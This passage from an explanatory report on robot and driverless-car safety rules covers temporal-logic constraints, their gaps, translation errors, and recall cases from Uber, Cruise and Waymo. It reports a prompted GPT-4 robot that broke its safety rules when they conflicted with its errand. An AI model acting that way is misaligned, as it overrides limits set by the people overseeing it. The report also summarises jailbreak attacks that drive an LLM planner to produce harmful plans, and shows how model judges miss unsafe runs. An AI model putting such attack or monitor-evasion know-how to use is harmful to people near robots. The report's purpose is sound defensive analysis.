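The main tests used requests designed to make the planner produce harmful plans. They covered seven kinds of harm, each in ten wordings and three simulated settings, for 210 trials per attack method. With the most effective method, the planner produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. RoboGuard let through every plan for the safe tasks. When the attacker also had access to RoboGuard's formulas and map, the rate of unsafe plans rose to 5.2%. On a real robot, all 35 harmful requests succeeded without RoboGuard and none with it, though zero failures in 35 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%.

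The program enforces whatever formulas it receives, so Ravichandran and colleagues trace the remaining failures to missing or unsuitable formulas. In some trials, for example, the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

They also tested how much the model's step-by-step reasoning matters. On the office maps alone, 4.3% of attacks succeeded against the full system. When the model had to write its formulas without reasoning first, this rose to 12.8%, and when they also made its output more random, it rose to 25.7%. The theorem is equally true of all three versions, so it can't tell a buyer which one to install. (These tests used GPT-4o, an old model by now, and a current one would probably write better formulas.)

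The designer's English rules also have to suit the setting. Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the privacy rule for a simulated disaster, because the robot's job was to find people, and added a rule against obstructing first responders. They dropped the rule about hazardous areas for a construction site, because the robot had to work in such areas.

### A formula for a doorway

RoboGuard's instructions to its language model include a suggested pattern for rules against blocking a region a:

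G(goto(a) → F(!goto(a)))

Whenever the current command is "go to a", the formula requires some later command to be something else. This would not stop a robot from blocking a doorway. That conclusion follows from the formula and the published list of commands, but Ravichandran and colleagues do not report a robot failing in this way.

Consider a plan with two steps. The answer command gives the user a reply and doesn't move the robot.

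| Step | Command | Is goto(doorway) true? | Where is the robot afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goto(doorway) | Yes | In the doorway |
| 2 | answer("I have arrived") | No | In the doorway |

At step 1, the "if" part of the formula is true, so the plan needs a later step with a different command, which step 2 provides. At step 2, the "if" part is false, so the formula requires nothing. The plan therefore satisfies the rule, but the robot stands in the doorway until someone gives it another task. The rule misses this because the proposition goto(doorway) describes the command the robot is carrying out, while whether people can get past depends on where the robot is.

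The "if" part turns out to have no effect at all. When goto(a) is true, the formula demands a later step where it is false. When goto(a) is false, the current step already is such a step. Either way F(!goto(a)) holds, so the whole formula is equivalent to

GF(!goto(a))

which only requires the robot to keep returning to commands other than "go to a". In a plan that ends, it is enough for the last command to be something else.

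The rule doesn't cover other commands that move the robot. RoboGuard's inspect command, for example, drives the robot to the region next to the object it is inspecting. If an exit sign hangs beside the doorway, inspect(exit_sign) can park the robot there without goto(doorway) being true. Simple bans have a similar weakness. The goto command finds the most efficient path to its destination, so goto(lift) might take the robot across a wet floor even though the plan satisfies G(!goto(wet_floor)). The navigation software would have to keep the robot off the wet floor separately.

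#### Writing a better rule

A better rule needs a proposition about position. Let in_doorway be true whenever any part of the robot is inside the doorway, according to its position sensors. Then

G(in_doorway → F(!in_doorway))

is false if the robot stays in the doorway for good. But LTL has no clock, so the robot could stay for an hour. STL can add a deadline:

G(in_doorway → F[0,5](!in_doorway))

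Now every moment in the doorway must have a moment outside it within the next five seconds. A robot could still satisfy this by backing out for a tenth of a second every five seconds and rolling in again. One more operator closes that gap:

G(in_doorway → F[0,5] G[0,10](!in_doorway))

Within five seconds of any moment in the doorway, the robot must begin a stretch of at least ten seconds outside it.

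This version takes more work to enforce. RoboGuard's plan checker can't evaluate it in advance, because a list of commands contains no positions or times, so a monitor has to track the robot as it moves. The robot also has to check that the far side is clear before it enters, because a person standing there could make the rule impossible to keep.

The rule is still incomplete. If the robot parks just outside the doorway, or puts a box down in it, the formula is still true even though nobody can get out. A rule about the width left free for people would address the harm more directly. It would also allow a small robot to wait in a wide entrance, which the position rule needlessly forbids.

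### Can people spot the error?

Engineers often argue that an explicit rule has an advantage over a neural network because people can read it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, found that none had tested it on people other than their own authors, and then reported a test of its own.

Sixty-two people, most without training in formal logic, learned a simple game of capture the flag played on a grid. Each then judged 30 STL rules, deciding whether every plan that satisfied the rule would win the game, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the rule. They earned money for correct answers.

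Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rules in the test were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval, so they were more accurate on valid rules than on invalid ones. For a safety reviewer, approving an invalid rule is a worse error than rejecting a valid one. People who knew formal methods scored higher on average, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Presenting the formulas as English text or a decision tree didn't measurably improve accuracy, although participants preferred the text.

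The task was new to everyone, and nobody had software to help, so practised engineers checking familiar rules should do better. But the formulas were short, at 17 to 49 symbols, and a real robot would need many more.

Writing formulas is harder than reading them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after watching a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL to an audience. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it. They tested students taking a logic course and researchers who had used LTL. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

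| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Put an English sentence into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

These rates probably overstate how often people go wrong in everyday work, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had caused trouble in an earlier round. The kinds of mistake are more informative. When people wrote formulas, the most common one was to leave out a G. For the cup and the laptop, that would give

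holding_cup → not above_laptop

Without the G, the formula applies only to the first moment. If the gripper is empty when the robot starts, the formula is satisfied whatever the arm does with the cup afterwards. Many people who read formulas missed that "x until y" requires y to happen eventually. Such a reader would think that "upright U on_table" allows the robot to hold the cup upright forever.

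A different notation may help people understand a rule correctly. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) tested 20 people on rules for a block-sorting robot. They answered 65.0% of questions correctly with standard formulas and 86.3% with a version that splits the task into levels. The study left out people with low scores, so a wider group of readers would do worse with both.

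### How well do models translate English into logic?

If people write poor formulas, a language model could instead translate an English sentence into a formula. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for recent models. A translation counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula. The table gives the percentage of correct translations on three sets of instructions.

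| Translator | Robot errands | Unfamiliar nested formulas | Mine rover commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Schön and colleagues' own translator | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained for the task | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |

The rover commands are the easiest to translate because they combine up to three patterns from a known list, but the best model still got about 17 of 599 wrong. The nested formulas are harder because they put one condition inside another, as in "whenever you are at street 5, stay out of the parking lot until you reach house 4".

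The translator that Schön and colleagues built is small enough to run on a robot without an internet connection. It answers a fixed set of questions about the instruction, such as whether there is a place the robot must never enter, and a program assembles the formula from the answers. For nested formulas, a second version builds the formula level by level, choosing all the symbols on one level at once. Every output is therefore grammatical, but the translator can be right only if the correct formula is among those it can build. For the robot errands, the questions covered 99.4% of the reference formulas, so most of the translator's mistakes there came from wrong answers.

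Correct grammar is poor evidence that a formula has the correct meaning. Zhan and colleagues tested somewhat older models on safety rules for household tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made no grammatical errors, but 28.4% and 23.4% of their formulas, respectively, differed in meaning from the reference. DeepSeek-V3.1 did better, with 84.5% of its formulas equivalent to the reference, but it gave no usable answer in 6.7% of cases. Some of the mismatched formulas may be stricter than the reference, so a mismatch would not necessarily allow harm.

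#### Asking when unsure

In *ConformalNL2LTL*, Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to control the error rate by having the software request help. The software builds the formula one symbol at a time. At each step, it gives a language model the same question several times and uses the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. In their example, the model has to name the object the robot should pick up. Three of its four usable answers refer to the red box and one to a green bottle, so the confidence scores are 75% and 25%.

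The software keeps every answer whose confidence is above a threshold. If one answer remains, it becomes part of the formula. If several remain, the software queries a second model in the same way and keeps only the answers that pass the threshold with both models. If there is still more than one, the user chooses. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, the calibration method engineers also use for camera errors. For each practice task, the researchers record the lowest confidence that either model assigned to the right answer at any step. They then set the threshold so that this value is above it for the required share of tasks.

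Sundarsingh and colleagues prove that the translation is correct at least as often as the user requires, for example in 99% of tasks. In one experiment, the method reached 99% while asking the user for help at a rate of 0.378%. In another, adding the second model cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%.

The proof assumes that new tasks resemble the practice tasks, and that the user picks the right answer when asked or stops the process if none is right. The studies of human readers make the second assumption doubtful, since the user may have to choose between operators such as G and F. Even a correct translation won't prevent a hazard that the original sentence left out. If "Keep the arm 10 cm from the pitcher" is translated perfectly, the cord will still drag the pitcher off the table.

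### Leaving the rules in English

Another way to avoid translation errors is to use a *robot constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language that a model applies to each situation without translating them first. It can include rules that no formula captures well, such as "don't frighten anyone". But no program can check exactly whether a plan obeys the constitution, so the check relies on another model's judgment.

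This affects how researchers measure success. In 2025, Sermanet and colleagues released the ASIMOV benchmark and a method for generating constitutions. According to Zhan and colleagues, ASIMOV describes safety in words and images and uses a model as the judge. It tests whether a model can recognize danger, not whether a robot moves safely.

Zhan and colleagues found that such judges can be unreliable on complete robot runs. In their simulations, a judge based on Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 95% of the safe runs correctly but got nearly 83% of the unsafe ones wrong, either by labelling them safe or by attributing the problem to the wrong part of the run. A model's approval is therefore weak evidence that a robot has behaved safely, though this doesn't show that ASIMOV's scores are wrong, because ASIMOV uses different questions.

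A robot with a long list of English rules may also fail to pick out the ones that apply, and so act without a rule that the list contains. Wu and colleagues tested this with a library of 93 rules on 150 combinations of task and scene that were not in the training data. People had marked which rules each combination needed. A small model trained to choose the applicable rules found 37.48% of them and chose exactly the right set in only four of the 150 cases. A standard text search that returned the same number of rules found 24.32%.

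To catch such omissions, Wu and colleagues added an inspector, a vision-language model that reviews each plan and restores missing rules. If a plan fails three times, the robot calls a person. In 30 new scenes, the inspector restored about 98% of the missing rules and correctly passed or failed plans in 90% to 97.7% of cases, depending on the model. The whole system did much worse in a separate trial, where it started without training and learned from each batch of ten scenes. People judged only 20% to 50% of the final plans in each batch to be both safe and complete. The 98% figure also covers only rules the annotators thought of, so a hazard they overlooked would not lower it.

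### Testing the rule before relying on it

Several checks can find errors in a rule before a robot uses it, and software can do some of them automatically.

#### Contradictions and idle conditions

A program can check for contradictions by searching for a sequence of events that satisfies all the rules. If there is none, the rules contradict each other. This check misses rules that conflict only in some situations. "Stop when anyone is within a metre" and "leave the doorway within five seconds" pass, because a robot in an empty building can obey both, but it can't if someone stays beside it in the doorway. Finding that conflict requires a model of the surroundings in which people can approach the robot, like the game that engineers solve to build a shield.

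A rule is *vacuous* when it is satisfied for a reason unrelated to safety. If the robot's software labels the cup a "mug", holding_cup is never true, and every movement satisfies G(holding_cup → not above_laptop). To check for this, an engineer can replace the second half of the rule with a condition that is never true and test the same recorded movements against it. If they still pass, the "if" part was never true, so the original rule didn't restrict any of them.

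A related test would have revealed the flaw in the doorway formula. The engineer replaces the formula's "if" part with "true" and checks whether the meaning has changed. Zhan and colleagues already compare formulas this way when they grade translations, by converting both formulas to automata and looking for a sequence that satisfies one but not the other. No such sequence exists for the doorway formula and its altered version, so the author would learn that the condition has no effect. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) builds a verification filter and a repair module into the translation itself.

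#### Examples for the author

Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example runs alongside a rule, and Greenman and colleagues' results give some support for this. When students in the 2021 course were asked whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula, 64 of 513 answers (about 12%) revealed a misconception. Among researchers, 4 of 116 answers did. Both groups made far more mistakes when writing formulas, though the questions were different.

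A *counterexample* is more useful than a random example because it satisfies the rule and still ends badly. The two-step plan is a counterexample to the doorway formula, and if the rule's author saw a picture of the robot parked in the exit, they would probably notice the problem. A program can find counterexamples only if the author has told it which outcomes are bad. For the pitcher, it would also need a model of the cord.

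SENTINEL also produces counterexamples, but it sends them to the planner. With this feedback, the share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 when the planner received comments from a judge model. The feedback helps the robot follow the rule as written, but if the rule is wrong, its author also has to see the counterexample.

Since people tend to approve whatever rule they are shown, Siu and colleagues also propose showing them several versions and asking which is right. A rule writer who had to choose between "not always on the epoxy floor" and "never on the epoxy floor" would be less likely to miss the difference.

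#### Questions about the situation

*ClarifySTL* (2026) adds clarifying questions to the translation from English to STL. How much they help probably depends on their wording. A building manager may not know whether a rule needs F or G, but can easily answer "May the robot wait in the doorway while it is doing something else?" or "How long may it stay there?" The second question would also show that the rule needs a clock.

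All these checks start from an existing rule, so they are poor at finding hazards that the rule omits. *Hazard analysis* starts from the harm instead. For Tsai and colleagues, the basic question is what an action could harm, and how. A pitcher can fall because the arm hits it, because another object hits it, because something pulls it, or because the table moves. The clearance rule covers only the first cause. A rule that the pitcher must not move covers all four, but the filter then has to predict which commands would move it.

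Tsai and colleagues also propose a test for this case. The tester keeps the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same in every run, and changes only whether the lamp's cord can pull the pitcher when the lamp moves. A robot that relies on the clearance rule will make the same movement each time.

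## Where have such gaps appeared in machines in use?

Driverless cars are robots with an unusually detailed public record of failure. In the United States, their makers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. The cars' software mixes learned networks with hand-written rules, and the reports rarely distinguish between them. The six cases below therefore show the kinds of gap that can open between a rule and the harm it should prevent, but they can't be used to estimate how often constraint injection fails.

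Companies write the defect reports about their own products. The form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank in the three reports used here, and Cruise entered "NR", so readers have to infer the cause from the descriptions of the defect and the repair.

### A pedestrian with no predicted path

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo running Uber's driving software, with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

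The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. An unknown object had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Pedestrians away from a crossing had no set goal either, but the software could predict their paths from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it discarded her past positions each time it changed her classification.

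| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between staying still and following the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
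| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

She was crossing towards the car's lane, but each time the software reclassified her, it treated her as an object with no history of movement. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 45 mph, 74 metres from the point of impact. Based on the recorded speeds, braking at about 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary, would have stopped it in time. The software didn't brake, because it predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

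#### A second without braking

When the software finally determined that she was in the car's path, a different rule delayed braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took control, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

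If the danger remained after that second, the software braked up to its limit only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, travelling at 43 mph. At Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 27 metres to stop. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, about 9 metres per second squared, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had responded instantly. A complete stop was barely possible, but hard braking would have made the impact much slower. Instead, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car was still travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before the car hit her.

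The delay makes some sense if an attentive person is ready to brake. The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console and looked down there for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

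#### The emergency brakes that Uber had disconnected

The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the car's brake module could not prioritize one command over the other if both systems sent one.

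Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. Volvo's system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. The outcomes differed mainly because Volvo's system braked at once and Uber's did not. In the 17 avoided collisions, this braking gave the woman time to walk clear.

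All three bounds failed in this crash. The rule model treated a moving person as a stationary object. The specification didn't cover pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk or braking to soften an unavoidable impact. At the interface, the simplest independent safeguard had no access to the brakes. Uber's repairs partly addressed each failure. The software now keeps an object's past positions when it reclassifies the object, and it brakes up to its limit even when it can't avoid a collision. Volvo's warning and braking systems also stay available while Uber's software is driving.

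### A safe manoeuvre with someone in the way

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian, as Just Auto reported.

The car was carrying out a fallback in which its software could make it pull over after a collision to avoid blocking traffic. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* describes the defect as pulling over when the car should have stayed where it was. The recall covered the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles.

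Pulling over after a minor bump between cars is sensible because a stopped car in a live lane is a hazard. The unstated assumption is that nobody is caught on or under the car. The rule model failed because the software chose its response without establishing that nobody was. The specification was also too simple if it treated leaving the lane as safe in itself.

A clearance rule doesn't solve this problem. Once h is negative, the barrier condition requires the robot to move so as to restore the distance. That is right when a gripper has come too close to someone's arm, but if the robot has caught the person's sleeve, the same movement drags them along. A robot that has made unexpected contact needs a separate rule about when it may move at all.

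Cruise took its driverless fleet off the road on 26 October. It then developed a software update and installed it first on test cars with human supervisors, according to a company statement reprinted by Autonomous Vehicle International.

### Two rules about school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove on while the lights were still flashing and the arm was still out.

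Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces cases of its cars driving past stopped school buses to a conflict between two reasonable rules. One required the car to stay still for the bus, and the other required it not to hold up priority vehicles, which included school buses. If the software determined that the waiting car was in the bus's way, the second rule could override the first, and the car would drive past.

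Both rules had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. It appeared after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The rule about priority vehicles was the same as before, but the condition that activated it was now true in situations where it had previously been false.

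The specification failed because it didn't give the stop arm priority, but the failure stayed hidden until the rule model changed. A test of the two rules with the old predictions would have passed, so engineers have to repeat such tests whenever they replace a component that supplies facts to the rules, even if the rules stay the same.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The new software no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying still for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the defect and no collisions, and it pointed out that the cars' sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working as the cars passed the buses. Those sensors provide a second layer of protection, but any car has very little room to stop when a child runs out from behind a bus.

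The recall may not have solved the problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. NHTSA has not yet published a conclusion. Correcting the order of two rules removes one cause of the violations, but it wouldn't help if, for example, a car failed to detect the stop arm.

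### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes repeatedly during 2026, both before and after a recall meant to prevent it.

| Dates in 2026 | Known events | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | 7 cars, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, then recalled 3,871 cars in June |
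| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Waymo issued a second recall, covering 4,488 cars |

The figures for April and May come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, the cars didn't recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that closed off the next lane. Waymo attributes the Bay Area incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

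These are different faults. A car that doesn't recognise the cones has the wrong facts, which is a failure of the rule model, while a car that recognises them but drives through to get away from something else has its rules in the wrong order. Better cameras would help only with the first fault. The filing gives both explanations together, so it is impossible to tell how many of the seven cars had each fault.

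The June repair addressed both. It improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority, and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone. Slowing down is a good precaution because the software doesn't have to be certain that the car is in a construction zone, but it doesn't help if the software detects no sign of one.

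Freeway trips resumed on 25 June. The later events in the table come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). There were thirteen events before the repair and eleven after it, so the repair was incomplete, but working out whether the rate rose or fell would require Waymo's freeway mileage for both periods. KQED's report *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes a spokesman for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) as saying that the latest incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

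#### The same mistake in seven cars

Seven cars made the mistake on one day in May, and three cars entered the same closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. Cars running the same software are especially likely to repeat an error because they interpret the same cones in the same way, though human drivers can also follow one another into a closed lane.

Uneventful trips past the same few arrangements of cones are therefore not independent trials, and even a thousand of them are weak evidence that the software will read a new arrangement correctly. When the software misreads an arrangement, every car that arrives may drive into the coned-off area until somebody reroutes the fleet.

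#### A police roadblock without a sign

The California order also cited an event on Interstate 280 on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles running a "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes, holding back traffic so that crews can clear debris or an accident ahead. Hogan didn't know the term when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

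No sign or lane marking shows that the road is closed. Suppose a car's rules let it pass a slower vehicle when the next lane is clear. While the patrol car is on the left, the right lane is clear, so the rule permits the pass. This rule is hypothetical because Waymo hasn't published the ones its cars use. But if the software treated the patrol car as ordinary slow traffic, the specification lacked a category for a vehicle that is closing the road. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

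Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in all five metropolitan areas where it had offered them, including those outside California. It continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The DMV will lift its restriction only when Waymo shows that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy for the closed-lane recall.

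### Floodwater that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car still drove into it at reduced speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on faster roads the car may slow down for such water but not stop.

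The filing doesn't explain why Waymo's software responded in this way. Slowing down may have been meant as a compromise between the risk of driving into water and the risk of stopping on a fast road, since many puddles are harmless. It is a poor compromise for deep water, because a car that enters at 20 mph instead of 40 may still lose control. The failure lies in the specification, because the software had the relevant information but the specified response was inadequate.

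On the day of the event, Waymo restricted its whole fleet of 3,791 cars rather than starting with a better rule for water. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The final remedy was still in development when Waymo filed the report in May.

The freeway pauses worked the same way. If engineers don't trust a rule in certain conditions, they can keep the machine out of those conditions while they work on the rule. This takes much less knowledge than writing a correct rule, but they still have to predict where the conditions will occur. The restriction on flooded roads is only as accurate as the weather forecast and the map. It also leaves anyone who needs a ride on those roads without service.

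### An officer who disappears from view

Waymo's other recall in November 2026 concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reported that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

An invented pair of formulas shows how a rule can go wrong here. A simple version is

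G (officer_signals_stop → stopped)

If officer_signals_stop is true only while the camera can see the signal, a passing lorry makes it false and the rule stops applying. The car may then pull out even though the officer's arm is still raised. An instruction to stop normally lasts until someone cancels it, which the "until" operator can express:

G (officer_signals_stop → (stopped U officer_signals_go))

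The lorry no longer matters, because only a signal to go releases the car. But if the officer leaves and the traffic lights take over again, the car waits at the intersection forever because no officer signals it to go. The rule needs a second way to end, such as evidence that the officer has gone, and the software has to distinguish an officer who has gone from one hidden behind a lorry.

Whatever Waymo's code looked like, this was mainly a failure of the rule model, in which a fact about the world remained true after the sensors stopped detecting it. The Uber software had a related weakness in that it discarded the woman's past positions, although its sensors had never stopped detecting her. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

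### Single failures and overall crash rates

According to Waymo's figures, cited by Potter, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance. Without this comparison, someone who read only recall reports would conclude that the cars are unusually dangerous.

The crash figures and the reports of these failures can both be accurate. The school-bus citations and the closed-lane events involved no collisions, so the crash figures don't include them. A fleet could keep improving its injury record while continuing to pass school buses. A low overall rate can also hide a high rate in an uncommon situation. If construction closures make up one mile in ten thousand, even very poor performance in them hardly changes the average, but road workers there still face the risk, and the car's good record elsewhere doesn't protect them.

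The overall figures also can't show how much the explicit rules contribute. A Waymo car may avoid crashes because of its hand-written rules, its learned driving, its sensors, its cautious speed or the roads the company chooses. Isolating the effect of the rules would require testing the same car with and without them, as researchers do with robot arms.

Some crashes are still under investigation. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records the opening of its investigation, and the NTSB opened one too. Until the agencies report their findings, nobody can fairly blame a faulty rule, since a car can follow a good rule and still have no room to stop.

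In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. The 12 school-bus citations fell within about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles contained no stopped school bus, so measuring how well the rule worked requires the share of stopped buses that the cars passed illegally. Waymo's recall report doesn't give the number of buses they met.

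## Do explicit rules protect better than training or instructions?

An engineer can put a rule in the robot's instructions, or train the policy to behave safely, instead of enforcing the rule with a filter. Either may be enough, and would avoid much of the geometry and logic that a filter needs.

In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) compared enforcing rules with stating them. GPT-4 chose the steps for a Spot robot, such as "walk to bookshelf", in a room with 23 objects and landmarks. The robot had two errands and up to ten rules for each. In one version, the rules were part of the prompt. In the other, GPT-4 translated them into linear temporal logic (LTL), experts checked the formulas, and an automaton tested every proposed step. If a step broke a rule, the software rejected it, sent the model the reason, and prompted it for another step.

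The enforced rules held in 100% of runs and the prompted rules in 34%, while both versions completed 98% of the errands. The prompted robot kept its rules in 75% of runs when it had fewer than five, and in none when it had more than five. In three further tests, the rules contradicted the errand. The prompted robot broke the rules, while the enforced version gave up the errand.

The gap between 100% and 34% overstates the benefit of enforcement. The enforced version received feedback on each mistake and got another try, so part of its advantage may come from the feedback. The automaton that blocked steps also defined what counted as safe, and the experiment assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures, so the setup nearly guaranteed a score of 100%. Many of the rules had little to do with harm, such as one that required the robot to turn on the coffee machine before picking up a book.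 A current model would probably also keep track of ten rules better than the GPT-4 of 2023.

In a simulated version of the experiment without the experts' check, the robot followed the enforced rules in 84% of runs on one set of tasks and 94% on another. Mistranslated rules lowered task completion to 76% and 88%. When the rules were only given in the prompt, the robot followed them in 54% to 62% of runs, so even unchecked formulas protected better than written instructions.

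### Telling a policy that controls the arm

A VLA has to turn a sentence about safety into a different movement, which is harder than choosing steps from a list, as GPT-4 did. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated household tasks, using an automaton that records violations but never intervenes.

They trained three versions of each policy, one with no safety requirement in its prompts, one with a requirement in plain English, and one with the same requirement as a temporal-logic formula. In the Jar tasks, the robot has to close a jar before lifting it. In the Stack tasks, it handles stacked tableware and boxes and must not drop or topple anything. The table gives the percentage of runs without a violation, counting only runs in which the robot touched a relevant object.

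| Policy | Jar: none | Jar: English | Jar: logic | Stack: none | Stack: English | Stack: logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 61.0 | 73.5 | 69.2 | 69.7 | 61.5 | 62.7 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 51.4 | 64.0 | 56.6 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 40.5 |
| SmolVLA | 30.3 | 41.6 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 24.6 | 19.2 |

The English sentence improved all three policies' results with the jars by 11 to 13 percentage points, but made two of the policies worse with the stacks. Each jar figure comes from at most 78 runs, so any one of these differences could be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for three in the same direction.

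Unlike the comparison with Spot, this experiment measures what words add to safe examples. All three versions learned from the same safe demonstrations, so even the policies with no safety sentence were trained only on examples in which the jar was closed first. The experiment doesn't include an enforced version, so it can't show how much a filter would have added. But even in the best result, more than a quarter of the runs had a violation.

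In another of their tests, replacing verbs and prepositions in the instruction with synonyms eliminated nearly all of SmolVLA's safe completions. It is risky to rely on a policy this sensitive to phrasing to enforce a safety rule.

### Training under a safety budget

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds safety into training. A simulated robot practised in a collection of 150,000 indoor scenes, earning a reward for completing tasks and a penalty of 1 for each unsafe event. The unsafe events were getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that had gone out of view, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking down precariously balanced objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove.

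The training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward J_r whose expected total cost J_c stays within a limit b. It does this by minimising

−J_r + λJ_c

where λ is a price on unsafe events. The price goes up while the average cost is above the limit and comes down when it is below. (With several kinds of cost, each has its own limit and price.)

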